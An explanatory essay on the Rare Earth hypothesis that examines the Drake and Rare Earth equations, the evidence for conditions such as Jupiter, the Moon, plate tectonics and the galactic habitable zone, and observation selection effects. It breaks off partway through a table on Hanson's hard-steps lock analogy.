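# The Rare Earth Hypothesis and the Great Filter

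## What the Rare Earth hypothesis claims

The Rare Earth hypothesis is the claim that microbial life may be common in the universe but complex life, meaning animals and other large multicellular organisms, is very rare because it needs many conditions that seldom occur together. The paleontologist Peter Ward and the astronomer Donald Brownlee, both at the University of Washington, set it out in *Rare Earth* (2000), a book for general readers. They argued against a view that the astronomers Carl Sagan and Frank Drake had popularized in the 1970s and 1980s. On that view, Earth is an ordinary rocky planet in an unexceptional part of a common type of galaxy, so whatever happened here has probably happened in many other places.

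Sagan and Drake were relying on the principle of mediocrity, also known as Copernicanism. *Fermi's Paradox* (Ćirković, 2009) defines its narrow form as the claim that nothing is special about the Earth, the Solar System or the Milky Way among similar objects. A broader form adds that we are typical, or nearly so, in our position in time and in any physical, chemical or biological respect. Typical does not mean random, since a point picked at random in the universe would almost certainly fall in the empty space between galaxies, as Ćirković notes. Anyone who uses the principle therefore has to choose what Earth is supposed to be typical of. Earth could be a typical rocky planet in other respects and still be very unusual in having animals.

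### The expected civilizations and the silent sky

Drake gave the optimistic view a numerical form in 1961, when he needed an agenda for the first scientific meeting on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. The Drake equation is

N = R∗ × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

where N is the number of civilizations in the Milky Way with which we might communicate. R∗ is the number of stars that form each year, fp the fraction of stars with planets, and ne the average number of planets fit for life around each star that has any. Then come the fraction of those planets on which life appears (fl), the fraction of living planets that produce intelligence (fi), the fraction of civilizations that release detectable signals (fc), and the number of years for which they go on doing so (L).

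The people at the 1961 meeting guessed that one new star forms each year, a fifth to a half of stars have planets, each of those stars has one to five suitable planets, 10 to 20% of civilizations send signals, and civilizations keep signalling for 1,000 to 100 million years. They set both fl and fi to 1, following the principle of mediocrity in assuming that because life and intelligence arose here, they will arise on every suitable planet. The lowest guesses give 20 civilizations and the highest give 50 million.

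Nobody has found any of these civilizations. Over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was. The Fermi paradox, named after that remark, is the conflict between the expectation that other civilizations exist and the absence of any sign of them. Their absence is puzzling because the galaxy is old compared with the time a spacefaring civilization would need to spread across it. Ćirković estimates that colonizing the Milky Way would take between one million and 100 million years, while Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. He also cites calculations by the astronomer Charles Lineweaver that put the median age of Earth-like planets at 6.4 billion years. Life on a typical one would then have had nearly two billion more years to develop than life on Earth.

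The Fermi paradox arises only if several assumptions hold together. Ćirković's list includes the assumptions that the sky is as empty of civilizations as it looks, that life arises by natural processes, and that Earth is typical (the principle of mediocrity). Ward and Brownlee kept the first two and rejected the third, at least for planets with animals.

### Common microbes, rare animals

Ward and Brownlee were optimistic about the chances of microbial life on other planets. Microbes on Earth live in very harsh places, such as hot vents on the sea floor and rock deep in the crust, and they seem to have appeared about as early as conditions allowed. A young planet with water and some chemistry may therefore have a fair chance of acquiring microbes.

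Animals have much stricter requirements. In the book's announcement, carried by SpaceNews in January 2000, Ward argued that animals take a vast amount of time to evolve and that temperature and water must stay close to equilibrium throughout. He thought few planets would meet these conditions. Brownlee added that for 90 percent of Earth's age "life was slime at the bottom of the ocean". Speaking to Astronomy for its article *Rare Earth hypothesis* (2022), he put Earth's total lifetime at about 12 billion years and guessed that the air suits animals for only 10 or 20 percent of it, so a visitor arriving at a random time would probably find no animals.

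The hypothesis needs both of its claims, that microbes are common and that complex life is rare. If microbes were rare too, complex life would still be rare, but because life rarely began, and large moons and drifting continents would have little to do with it. If microbes were common and usually gave rise to animals within a few billion years, animals would be common too. Together, the two claims place the main obstacle between microbes and animals. This matters for the Great Filter, the step or steps so improbable that almost no dead matter ever gives rise to a civilization that spreads visibly through space.

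Different discoveries would also count against each half of the hypothesis. Microbes on Mars would support the first half if they had arisen independently of Earth's, but would not affect the second. A long run of suitable but lifeless planets would count against the first. Ward told Astronomy that to test the second, astronomers should look for atmospheres with oxygen and for the light that chlorophyll reflects, since he doubts that anything could move or think quickly without a great deal of oxygen. Finding oxygen, though, would show only that a planet might suit animals.

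### The Rare Earth equation

Ward and Brownlee answered Drake with a product of their own. The Rare Earth equation gives the number of planets in the Milky Way that have complex life:

N = N∗ × ne × fg × fp × fpm × fi × fc × fl × fm × fj × fme

Some of the symbols have different meanings in the Drake equation. For example, fi concerns microbes here but intelligence in Drake's equation.

| Factor | Meaning in the Rare Earth equation |
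| --- | --- |
| N∗ | Number of stars in the Milky Way |
| ne | Average number of planets in a star's habitable zone, the range of distances at which a planet can keep liquid water on its surface |
| fg | Fraction of stars in the galactic habitable zone, the part of the galaxy said to have enough heavy elements, and few enough hazards, for complex life |
| fp | Fraction of stars with planets |
| fpm | Fraction of planets that are rocky rather than gaseous |
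| fi | Fraction of habitable planets on which microbial life arises |
| fc | Fraction of planets with microbes on which complex life evolves |
| fl | Fraction of a planet's lifetime during which complex life is present |
| fm | Fraction of planets with a large moon |
| fj | Fraction of planetary systems with a giant planet like Jupiter |
| fme | Fraction of planets with few enough extinction events |

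The factor fl converts the number of planets that ever have complex life into the number that have it at a given moment. The equation has no term for the evolution of intelligence or the invention of technology, so even a reliable value of N would only set an upper limit on the number of planets with civilizations that evolved from animal life.

Ward and Brownlee supplied the arguments but never gave a value for the probability of complex life, as Cramer, a physicist at their university, points out in the column *Intelligent Life in Our Galaxy?* (2021). Their caution was reasonable, because errors compound when many fractions are multiplied. If each of the nine fractions were wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of almost 20,000.

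In an invented example, the galaxy has 500 billion stars, each with one planet in the habitable zone, which is a generous assumption. If the nine fractions multiply to one in ten billion (10⁻¹⁰), the expected number of planets with complex life is 50, typically thousands of light-years from their nearest neighbours. If the fractions multiply to 10⁻¹², the expected number is 0.5. This is an average over many galaxies like ours. If each planet's chance is independent of the others', about 61% of such galaxies would have no complex life, 30% would have it on one planet and 9% on two or more. The Milky Way does have complex life, but so must any galaxy whose inhabitants can make this calculation.

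The figures 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹² are how small the combined fraction would have to be for complex life to be as rare as the hypothesis suggests; neither is a measurement. Ward and Brownlee took fg to be about 0.1, and Brownlee's guess about the age of animals makes fl 0.1 or a little more. If fp, fpm, fi and fj are all set to 1, the other three factors (complex life evolving, a large moon, few extinctions) must multiply to 10⁻⁸ for the total to reach 10⁻¹⁰. That is about one in 460 each if they are equal. Smaller values for the planet or Jupiter factors would allow these three to be somewhat larger, but with only nine factors, the product cannot reach 10⁻¹⁰ unless some of them are very small.

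### When the conditions share a cause

Multiplying fractions is safe in two cases. Either the conditions are independent, so that meeting one makes a planet no more and no less likely to meet another, or each fraction is stated conditionally, as the share of planets meeting this condition among those that already meet all the earlier ones. For three conditions A, B and C the second rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

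and it holds whether or not the conditions are connected.

Some of the features that make Earth habitable may share a cause. A body about the size of Mars probably struck the young Earth, and the debris formed the Moon. The same impact may also have delivered water and helped to start plate tectonics, the movement of the slabs that make up Earth's outer shell, although these ideas are less certain. Suppose, for illustration, that one rocky planet in 100 gets a large moon, one in ten gets enough water and one in ten gets plate tectonics. If the three were independent, one planet in 10,000 would have them all. But if a giant impact reliably brings all three, then every planet with a large moon also has the other two. One planet in 100 would then have all three, and assuming independence would make such planets look 100 times rarer than they are.

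Connections between factors can also make the true figure smaller than their product. Stars toward the centre of the galaxy are rich in the heavy elements that rocky planets need, but they also have more exploding stars nearby. If half of all stars had enough heavy elements and half were safe from explosions, multiplying the two fractions would give a quarter with both, but the two halves might hardly overlap. The Rare Earth equation avoids this particular problem by putting both requirements into the single factor fg.

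The definition of fc in the Rare Earth equation is less precise. Taken literally, fc is the share of all planets with microbes that go on to produce complex life, so it already includes any benefit from a large moon or few mass extinctions. Multiplying by fm and fme, the terms for those two conditions, counts them twice. The product is correct only if fc means the share among planets that already have a large moon, a giant neighbouring planet and a low extinction rate, and nobody can observe that group.

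Forgan and Rice, astronomers at the University of Edinburgh, say the weakness of the whole hypothesis is the assumption that its conditions are independent of one another, which its users rarely state. They give the example of Jupiter. Planets shift one another's orbits as they form, so without Jupiter the Earth as it is today might never have formed. Ćirković similarly objects that asking about Earth without Jupiter is self-contradictory because both belong to one system, so the useful comparison is between whole planetary systems with and without a giant planet.

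### A simulated galaxy

Forgan and Rice made an early attempt to quantify the hypothesis in *Numerical Testing of The Rare Earth Hypothesis using Monte Carlo Realisation Techniques* (2010). A Monte Carlo simulation runs a model repeatedly with inputs drawn at random from chosen distributions, to show how much the results vary. Forgan and Rice simulated galaxies of a billion stars, with planets where life could develop through a series of difficult steps. Comet impacts, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts sometimes set life back or wiped it out. They ran 30 galaxies under each of two sets of rules.

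The baseline rules asked only for a suitable temperature. Microbes could form on a planet with a surface between 0 and 100 °C, and animals on one between 4 and 50 °C, limits that came from Ward and Brownlee. The Rare Earth rules kept these and added four conditions for animals:

- a planet of 0.5 to 2 Earth masses
- a star of 0.5 to 1.5 solar masses
- at least one moon
- at least one planet of more than ten Earth masses farther out

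Planets with animals became 10,000 times rarer than under the baseline. Microbes were unaffected "by construction", as Forgan and Rice put it, because the four conditions applied only to animals. The model therefore assumed the first half of the hypothesis rather than testing it. It largely assumed the second half too, because it allowed no animals on any planet that failed one of the four conditions. It measured how often planets in one model galaxy meet all four conditions at once, but could not show whether animals need a moon or an outer giant.

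That frequency depends on the model, which treated moons crudely. Forgan and Rice counted as a moon any object lighter than Pluto within a planet's gravitational reach, and they conceded that this might not reproduce the rule of thumb that about a quarter of rocky planets have a substantial moon. The published method is also inconsistent, because the lightest objects the model generated had the mass of our Moon, which is more than five times that of Pluto. The program presumably did something slightly different. Forgan and Rice also added all four conditions at once, so their results don't show how much of the ten-thousandfold drop came from the moons. And because they drew planets from statistical distributions instead of simulating their formation, the model leaves out the shared history of Earth and Jupiter, which they had raised as a problem themselves.

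Even with these strict rules, hundreds of planets with intelligent life remained in each mock galaxy. The Milky Way has roughly a hundred times as many stars, so the equivalent figure is in the tens of thousands, far above the 50 planets of the worked example. Forgan and Rice sensibly trusted the comparison between their two sets of rules more than any absolute count. Still, the four conditions left many planets with intelligent life. If a quarter of rocky planets have a substantial moon, then by the earlier arithmetic, the evolution of complex life and the avoidance of extinctions must together contribute a factor of one in 25 million.

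Later simulations have not produced a firm estimate of the number of civilizations in the galaxy. Cramer described one by Xiang Cai and colleagues that followed Sun-like stars with Earth-like planets and varied three unknowns: how readily life starts, how long it takes to become intelligent, and how likely intelligent life is to destroy itself. Across 18 combinations, the peak number ranged from 25 to 7.8 million. Cramer thought such estimates were too high because the model left out several of Ward and Brownlee's conditions, including the large moon. He also conceded that it isn't clear whether intelligent life would have developed on Earth without it.

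## The proposed conditions and the evidence for them

Astronomers and geologists have learned enough since 2000 to check much of Ward and Brownlee's list of conditions. James Kasting, a geoscientist at Penn State, reviewed the book in 2001 and argued that many of its points could equally support the view that complex life is common. He later devoted a chapter to the question in *How to Find a Habitable Planet* (2010). His former doctoral student Ramses Ramirez reassessed the list in *A 20th Anniversary Review of Ward and Brownlee's 'Rare Earth'* (2020) and concluded that complex life might well be rare, but that the evidence leaves plenty of room for doubt.

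### Jupiter as a shield

Many comets fall towards the Sun from far beyond the planets. Jupiter, with about 300 times Earth's mass, ejects a large share of them from the Solar System before they can hit anything. Wetherill (1994), in *Possible consequences of absence of Jupiters in planetary systems*, simulated systems with "failed Jupiters", planets that stopped growing at about the size of Uranus or Neptune. Comets struck the inner planets of these systems about 1,000 times as often as in ours. Ward and Brownlee inferred that animals need a planet like Jupiter to protect them. Later accounts often give a higher figure. Ramirez writes that Jupiter reduces impacts by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and Popular Science's *Where Should We Look For Earth's Twin?* gives a factor of 10,000, but Wetherill's summary gives only the figure of 1,000.

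Hardly anyone tested the idea further until Jonathan Horner and Barrie Jones ran simulations in which they changed Jupiter's mass and counted the hits on Earth. *Quantifying Jupiter's influence on the Earth's impact flux* (Horner and Jones, 2012) summarises the results. For asteroids and short-period comets, each run followed about 100,000 objects for ten million years. The real Earth is too small to collect enough hits in that time, so they enlarged it to a radius of a million kilometres. Long-period comets return too seldom to produce enough hits even on the enlarged Earth, so they estimated the danger from how many of these comets stayed in the Solar System.

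| Objects | Share of today's impacts | Impact rate with little or no Jupiter | Effect of raising the planet's mass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near-Earth asteroids | Perhaps three-quarters | About 30% of the present rate | Rate climbs to nearly twice the present one at 0.10 to 0.25 Jupiter masses, then falls |
| Short-period comets | Much of the rest | About the present rate | Rate peaks in the same range, then falls |
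| Long-period comets | Perhaps 5% | Above the present rate | Rate falls throughout |

A planet a little lighter than Saturn is therefore the most dangerous neighbour for Earth, because it is heavy enough to throw comets towards Earth but too light to clear them away quickly. For asteroids, the cause is a resonance, a zone where the regular tugs of the giant planets make orbits unstable. In a system with a lighter Jupiter, this zone lies farther out and disturbs more of the asteroid belt. Only long-period comets behave as the shield argument requires. Horner, Jones and Chambers (2009) found in *Jupiter – friend or foe? III* that these comets hit Earth most often when there is no giant planet.

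A rough calculation from these figures shows that Jupiter's shielding against long-period comets has little effect on the total number of impacts. Suppose asteroids cause 75% of impacts, short-period comets 20% and long-period comets 5%. After 100 million simulated years, about two and a half times as many long-period comets remained without Jupiter as with it. If their impacts rose in the same proportion, removing Jupiter would still cut total impacts to a little over half their present number.

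This calculation assumes that a system without a Jupiter has as many asteroids and comets as ours, but Wetherill disagreed. Part of his thousandfold increase came from comet reservoirs that stay much fuller when no giant planet has emptied them, whereas Horner and Jones started every run with the same number of objects. Nobody knows how much debris such systems keep. Kasting calls a Jupiter-sized neighbour "a mixed blessing", and that still seems right. *Predictive Rankings of the Probability for Temperate Terrestrial Worlds* (2026) reports that opinion is divided on whether Jupiter made Earth more or less habitable.

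Giant planets may matter more while rocky planets are forming than they do later as shields. Jupiter probably helped to supply Earth's water by scattering icy material inwards. Systems with two giants like Jupiter and Saturn seem to be uncommon, but *Planetesimal Scattering Efficiency of Cold Giant Planet Architectures* (2025) found that a single Jupiter on a moderately elongated orbit scatters material about as efficiently as the pair does. The claim that a giant planet is needed as a shield has lost most of its support, but whether one is needed to deliver water remains open.

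### The Moon and the tilt of the axis

Earth's axis is tilted about 23.5° from upright, which causes the seasons. The axis slowly circles like a spinning top's, while the gravity of the other planets makes Earth's orbit tilt back and forth at several slow rates. If the axis circles at close to one of those rates, small pushes add up and the axis's tilt can change greatly. The Moon's gravity makes the axis circle too fast for this to happen, so its tilt stays between 22.1° and 24.5°.

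In 1993 Jacques Laskar and colleagues calculated that without the Moon the tilt of Earth's axis could vary chaotically from 0° to about 85°. At 85° each pole would point almost straight at the Sun in its summer. Ward and Brownlee concluded that the climate of a moonless Earth would swing too violently for complex life.

Laskar's method maps the tilts that are possible but does not show how long a planet takes to reach them. Lissauer, Barnes and Chambers (2012), in *Obliquity variations of a moonless Earth*, simulated how a moonless Earth's tilt would change over up to four billion years. The tilt varied much more than the real Earth's does, but over hundreds of millions of years it typically stayed within a band 20° to 25° wide. No run with normally behaving planets covered more than 65% of Laskar's range. They concluded that an Earth-like planet does not seem to need a large moon to keep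 its tilt steady long enough for advanced life to develop.

Ramirez reads the same paper differently, giving the variation as about 50°, and thinks the resulting temperature changes would still be catastrophic for complex life. His figure is close to 65% of 85°, which is 55°, so it looks like the outer limit of the simulations, not their typical result. Lissauer told Live Science (*Alien Planets May Not Need Big Moons to Support Life*) that the tilt never reached 40° in runs of 100 million years. Even so, a 20° band is eight times as wide as Earth's present one. *On the Spin-axis Dynamics of a Moonless Earth* (2014) points out that the speed of the changes also matters, because species can adapt more easily to a slow drift than to a fast one.

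Kasting objects that if Earth turned once in twelve hours, its tilt would not vary chaotically even without the Moon. A faster spin makes a planet bulge more at the equator, which makes its axis swing round faster, as the Moon's pull does. The Moon's tides have slowed Earth's spin, so a moonless Earth might well spin faster, but that depends on whether it underwent the giant impact that formed the Moon. Ramirez answers that without the impact Earth might have ended up much drier. Kasting's objection weakens the case for the Moon as a stabilizer, but the impact's role in supplying water remains untested.

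### Plate tectonics and the carbon cycle

Plate tectonics has a larger part in the hypothesis, because Ward and Brownlee regarded it as Earth's thermostat. The thermostat is the carbonate-silicate cycle, which moves carbon between air and rock:

1. Carbon dioxide dissolves in rain and forms a weak acid.
2. The acid breaks down silicate rocks on land, and rivers carry the dissolved products to the sea.
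3. Shell-building organisms and chemical reactions turn them into calcium carbonate on the sea floor.
4. Moving plates drag the sea floor down into the Earth, where heat and pressure release the carbon dioxide.
5. Volcanoes return the gas to the air.

When the climate warms, weathering speeds up. Rain and chemical reactions remove carbon dioxide faster, which weakens the greenhouse effect and cools the planet. When the planet freezes, weathering slows while volcanoes keep emitting carbon dioxide, so the gas builds up and warms the planet. The adjustment takes around a million years, fast enough to offset the Sun's gradual brightening. If nothing carried the carbonate back down, carbon would build up in the rocks and the volcanoes might run short of it.

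Ward and Brownlee argued that plate tectonics is rare because, among the 20 largest rocky bodies in the Solar System, only Earth has it. Kasting replied that only Earth and Venus are large enough to have kept the necessary heat, and that Venus lacks the water that would lubricate its plates. By his count, one candidate in two has plate tectonics. Stern and Gerya (2024), in *The importance of continents, oceans and plate tectonics*, count four rocky bodies with actively churning interiors, one of which has plates. All three counts are fair, but none is much of a guide to other systems.

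Geologists also disagree about when the plates began to move, with proposed dates from 4.2 billion to 0.85 billion years ago. Stern and Gerya favour a late start. Distinctive rocks that form where sea floor spreads and begins to sink appear in quantity about 870 million years ago, followed by signs of continued sinking about 750 million years ago and of colliding continents about 600 million years ago, which is the order in which a growing network of plates should produce them. Stern and Gerya think Earth had a single unbroken lid for at least 600 million years before that. Other geologists think the modern system began more than 2.5 billion years ago and suspect that some of the rocks missing from the older record never formed in the hotter early Earth.

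A late start to plate tectonics would help explain why animals took so long to appear. Colliding plates raised mountains, erosion washed phosphorus and other nutrients from them into the sea, and algae flourished and released oxygen. Drifting continents also kept breaking up habitats, which encourages new species to evolve. Stern and Gerya place this burst of activity at about the same time as the first animals. The timing suggests a link, but they also accept an earlier episode of plate motion, from about 2.05 to 1.8 billion years ago, which produced no animals.

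The late date also weakens the thermostat argument. If Earth had a single lid between 1.6 and 1 billion years ago, it still stayed warm and free of glaciers under a Sun 5 to 20% dimmer than today's. In some models, a planet without plates could stay warm because volcanoes bury carbonate-rich crust under fresh lava until the crust sinks and releases its carbon. Stern and Gerya treat the question as unsettled. Plates may therefore matter more for nutrients and oxygen than for a mild climate.

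Ward and Brownlee also proposed that a planet needs a magnetic field to keep particles from the Sun from stripping away its air. Kasting points out that Venus has no field of its own and is closer to the Sun, yet its atmosphere is about 100 times as thick as ours. He thinks a planet's size matters more. Ramirez replies that Venus's dense carbon dioxide resists stripping in a way that breathable air would not, and that Mars probably lost air after it lost its field. Since Mars is also small, we can't tell from its case whether its size or the loss of its field was responsible.

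### Stern and Gerya's estimate

Stern and Gerya then estimated how many planets with life have oceans, dry land, and tectonic plates that have moved for at least 500 million years. They think a technological species needs all of these, because early life depends on water while fire and electricity require land.

Their first fraction depends on the amount of water. An Earth-sized planet with less than about 0.3 times the water in Earth's oceans could not sustain plate tectonics, and one with more than 1.2 times would have almost no land. They compared this range with the amounts that planets might receive, which run from nothing to 3.8% of the planet's mass in one set of models, or to 55% if one includes icy ocean worlds. This gave a fraction between 0.0002 and 0.01. For the second fraction, which covers plate tectonics, they took an estimate that a third of stars have the right chemistry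 and halved it because about half of rocky planets are too small, which gave less than 0.17. Multiplying the two fractions gives less than 0.00003 at the low end and less than 0.002 at the high end.

The water fraction is the weak point. Stern and Gerya divided the width of the permitted band by the width of the whole range, which in effect treats every amount of water as equally likely. But planets could easily cluster near Earth's value or far from it. Stern and Gerya checked their answer against simulated planets around red dwarfs, the smallest and most common stars, and found a fraction between 0.0006 and 0.0022, which is inside their range. They chose a strict upper limit for water, though. Another model they cite leaves some land exposed with two or three times as much water as Earth's oceans hold, which would make the band two or three times as wide.

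Even taken at face value, 0.00003 is about 300,000 times the combined fraction of 10⁻¹⁰ that would leave only 50 planets with complex life in the earlier example. A need for oceans, land and plate tectonics could make complex life much scarcer without making it nearly unique. This group has held up best of the original conditions, although nobody has yet detected plate tectonics outside the Solar System.

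### Stars, orbits and the number of planets

Ward and Brownlee cited a calculation that a planet must orbit between 0.95 and 1.15 astronomical units (AU) from the Sun to stay habitable as the Sun brightens. One AU is Earth's distance from the Sun. Kasting's classical habitable zone runs from 0.95 to about 1.67 AU. The first range covers a star's history and the second a single moment, so they don't directly conflict.

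Near the outer edge of the classical zone, a planet needs carbon dioxide at several times Earth's air pressure to stay warm, and that much would poison animals. Ramirez calculated how much they could tolerate from the way gases dissolve in fats and act as narcotics, and checked the result against experiments. Many land animals could adapt to about 0.1 bar of carbon dioxide, a tenth of Earth's air pressure, and he found that this would keep a planet warm out to about 1.31 astronomical units. That makes the zone for complex life half as wide as the classical one, if animals elsewhere breathe much as ours do. *The Cosmic Zoo* notes a broader objection, that planets unlike Earth could keep surface water over a much wider range of orbits.

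The book's account of how many stars have planets is out of date. Ward and Brownlee wrote that only 5 to 6% of stars had planets and that most of these planets were hot Jupiters, giants that circle very close to their stars and were the easiest kind for early searches to detect. NASA's Kepler space telescope has since shown that nearly all stars have planets, while only about 1% of stars roughly like the Sun have a hot Jupiter. Ramirez reports that about 9% of Sun-like and somewhat hotter or cooler stars have a rocky planet in the classical zone, as do 15 to 45% of red dwarfs. For his narrower zone, he suggests 5 to 10% overall. Ward and Brownlee also doubted that double stars have planets, but astronomers have now found many.

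Red dwarfs could therefore hold most of the galaxy's temperate rocky planets, if those planets are habitable. But a young red dwarf shines far more brightly than it will later, and may boil away a planet's oceans before it dims. In some models, these planets instead end up with oceans so deep that their weight shuts off volcanoes and plate motion. Red dwarfs also have few giant planets. *Mid-to-Late M Dwarfs Lack Jupiter Analogs* (2023) points out that such systems may have no way of delivering asteroids to their inner planets, and *Life on Exoplanets In the Habitable Zone of M-Dwarfs?* (2022) considers the possibility that life needs those impacts to begin. If both are right, planets around red dwarfs would lack microbes as well as animals, which would count against the hypothesis's claim that microbial life is common.

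The Sun is less odd than the book suggested. It has more iron than the average star, but about a tenth of stars have even more. It does seem calmer than nearly all similar stars astronomers have measured, though this calm could be temporary.

### The galactic habitable zone

Guillermo Gonzalez, Brownlee and Ward proposed the galactic habitable zone in 2001. A shortage of heavy elements sets its outer edge, and exploding stars and gamma-ray bursts set its inner edge. Lineweaver and colleagues calculated in 2004 that the zone is a ring about 23,000 to 29,000 light-years from the galaxy's centre, containing at most 10% of its stars. Gonzalez, Brownlee and Ward put the share at no more than 5%.

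Later work has made the edges of this ring less distinct. Stars drift inwards and outwards over billions of years, so a star's present position is a poor guide to the material it formed from or the dangers its planets have survived. *Shaping Galactic Habitability* (2025) includes this drift in its model. It also reconsiders whether giant planets are a hazard to rocky ones, as earlier models assumed, because surveys have found the two together more often than chance would predict. The hypothesis also implied that the Sun should rarely pass through the crowded spiral arms, but the astronomer Karen Masters calculates that it crosses a major arm about every 100 million years.

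The basic argument about heavy elements and explosions still holds, but it rules out only about nine in ten stars, which would leave 20 to 40 billion in the ring. Ramirez adds that millions of these lie within a few hundred light-years of the Sun, so the galaxy's dangerous regions cannot explain a lack of complex life nearby.

### An upper limit, and a further condition

In 2024, Manuel Scherf, Helmut Lammer and Laurenz Spross combined several of these conditions to estimate the maximum number of Earth-like habitats in the galaxy's disc. They defined these as rocky planets in the zone for complex life, with air made mostly of nitrogen and oxygen. They included only conditions for which they could find a defensible rate, such as the star's type and place in the galaxy, the stability of the atmosphere, and the presence of both oceans and land. Their best estimate of the maximum was about 250,000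 planets if the air may contain up to 10% carbon dioxide, and about 60,000 if the limit is 1%. In both cases, the uncertainty range extends to several million planets.

An upper limit of 250,000 is 5,000 times the 50 planets in the earlier example. Scherf, Lammer and Spross left out the origin of life and the need for working carbon and nitrogen cycles because they had no rates for them, so the true number could be far lower.

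Craig Walton and colleagues proposed another such condition in 2026. Life needs phosphorus for its genetic material and nitrogen for its proteins, and both have to remain in a young planet's rocky mantle while molten iron sinks to form the core. If the mantle has too little oxygen, the phosphorus sinks with the iron. If it has too much, the mantle keeps its phosphorus but loses nitrogen. Earth fell in the narrow range between. Nobody has measured how many other rocky planets did, but astronomers can determine a star's composition from its light, which gives them some idea of how much oxygen was available when its planets formed.

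## What one inhabited planet can tell us

Ward and Brownlee drew their conditions from Earth, the only planet known to have animals. For any feature F, such as a large moon, the reasoning has the same form:

1. Earth has F.
2. Complex life needs F.
3. F is rare among planets.
4. Therefore, complex life is rare.

If the three premises are true, the conclusion follows. The first is easy to check, and astronomers can in principle settle the third by counting. The argument depends most on the second, which is also the hardest to test. To learn whether animals need a large moon, biologists would want to compare many inhabited planets with and without one. But the only inhabited planet we know is Earth, which has a large moon, animals and countless other features. From Earth alone, we cannot tell which of these features animals need and which merely happen to be here.

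### Unusual or essential

The astronomer David Darling objected to the Rare Earth hypothesis in 2001. The Space Review's *Not-so-rare Earth?* quotes him as saying that "there is going to be something idiosyncratic about every planet in space". He argued that Earth's oddities matter only if they are also essential for complex life, and he had seen nothing to suggest that any was. If planets can be odd in 100 independent ways, and one planet in 100 is odd in each, then about 63% of planets are odd in at least one way. The inhabitants of any of those planets could base a rare-planet argument on its oddity.

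A rare feature would be better evidence if someone had named it before looking. If a quarter of rocky planets have a large moon, creatures that don't need one still have a 25% chance of living under one, while creatures that need one are certain to. Finding a large moon would then multiply the odds that they need one by four. Ward and Brownlee chose their features after studying Earth, so the full fourfold increase does not apply to their case.

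The biologist Jack Cohen and the mathematician Ian Stewart attacked the second premise in *Evolving the Alien* (2002). According to the review *Alien Evolution* (2014), they called Ward and Brownlee's arguments too parochial and thought the discovery of life in extreme environments on Earth had partly refuted them. The London Review of Books' *Forget the Klingons* describes their scorn for "habitable zone" thinking and their interest in creatures with an entirely different chemistry. They also called the hypothesis circular. If "complex life" in practice means animals like Earth's, it will naturally need a planet like Earth.

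The point about extreme environments is weak, because most organisms there are microbes, which should be common according to the hypothesis. The charge of circularity is harder to answer. Defenders can limit the hypothesis to life resembling Earth's animals, but then they can't use it to make claims about other kinds of life.

Their best reply is that a known physical mechanism can show something is necessary without a second inhabited planet. Oxygen is an example. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) collects estimates of how much oxygen animals, people and fire need. The simplest animals need perhaps 0.1 to 1% of today's level, people need 53 to 59% to live somewhere permanently, and an open fire needs about 88%. The figure for fire depends on chemistry, which is the same everywhere.

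In one laboratory experiment, clumps of yeast evolved to be much larger both without oxygen and at 72% of today's level, but stayed close to their original size at 27%. A modest amount of oxygen may therefore have held back the evolution of large organisms, although yeast lacks the beating hairs that the ancestors of animals probably used to draw in water.

A mechanism supports the second premise only if it links a planetary condition to the existence of animals. Physics explains how the Moon steadies Earth's axis, but it is much less certain that a less steady axis would leave a planet without animals. The oxygen argument is stronger, though it still assumes that organisms elsewhere get their energy as those on Earth do.

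### Earth without Jupiter

Another way to test whether a feature is necessary is to ask what Earth would be like without it, as Horner and colleagues did when they removed Jupiter from today's Solar System. Ćirković calls the question self-contradictory. He objects that Rare Earth theorists change one part of a connected system and assume the rest would stay the same, and he adds that a planet that formed without Jupiter might not deserve to be called Earth.

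"Self-contradictory" is too strong, because removing Jupiter from a simulation is a reasonable way to find out what Jupiter does now. But it is poorly suited to estimating how many planetary systems are safe for animals, since a system that never had a Jupiter would also have different asteroids, water and rocky planets.

Ćirković's objection therefore weakens arguments about single parts of the Solar System, mainly Jupiter as a shield and the Moon as a stabilizer. An Earth that never had a Moon would probably also have missed the giant impact, which affected Earth's spin and water. The objection also weakens some of the rebuttals, because simulations of a moonless Earth remove the Moon and leave everything else the same.

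This objection doesn't apply to conditions that any planet would have to meet whatever its history, such as liquid water, enough oxygen and air that isn't poisonous. It also doesn't apply to comparisons between whole populations, such as stars with many heavy elements and stars with few. It applies only partly to plate tectonics. Nobody can say what else would be different about an Earth without moving plates, but the claim that a planet needs some way to recycle its carbon doesn't depend on knowing that.

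### The view from a planet that succeeded

Even a perfect account of Earth's history would come from a biased sample. This bias is called an observation selection effect, and it arises because observers can exist only where the conditions for observers were met. If one galaxy had a million planets with intelligent life and another had only one, observers in both would find that intelligent life arose on their home planet. Because they would be certain to find this in either galaxy, they could not use it to determine which one they live in.

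Observers always live on a planet that meets their needs, whether a million other planets do or none. This undercuts the argument that life and intelligence must be common because they arose here, which the 1961 meeting used to set two terms of the Drake equation to 1. It also undercuts the argument that complex life must be rare because Earth suits it so well.

Ćirković's *On the First Anthropic Argument in Astrobiology* applies this reasoning to comet and asteroid impacts. The Rare Earth hypothesis predicts that planets in other systems are hit more often, on average, than Earth. If animals need a system with few impacts, we would find ourselves in one whether such systems were rare or common, so Earth's record cannot confirm the prediction. The record may also make disasters look less common than they are, because nobody is left to study the planets that had the worst ones.

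Selection effects also help with another of Ćirković's worries, that if someone claims complex life arose naturally against odds of 10¹⁰⁰ to one, an opponent can reply that a miracle is more likely. The observable universe has about a billion trillion stars, so at less extreme odds, such as one in a trillion per star, complex life would still arise around about a billion of them, and each time it might look like a miracle to the inhabitants. At 10¹⁰⁰ to one, this answer works only if the universe is vastly larger than the part we can see.

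### Five locks in an hour

We may learn more from the dates of events in Earth's history than from the fact that they happened. The economist Robin Hanson's *The Great Filter* (1998) distinguishes two kinds of step, which helps explain why. A discrete step, such as a planet forming around the right kind of star, must succeed within a short period or fail for good. In a trial-and-error step, such as an improbable mutation, failure today hardly affects the chance of success tomorrow. Microbes can fail to produce the mutation for billions of years and still succeed.

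Hanson illustrated trial and error with five combination locks that someone must open by guessing, in order, within one hour. Each extra dial makes a lock ten times as hard to open. The last column gives the average times in the rare cases where all five locks open within the hour.

| Lock | Expected time (hours) | Average time when all five open (hours) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
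| Two dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
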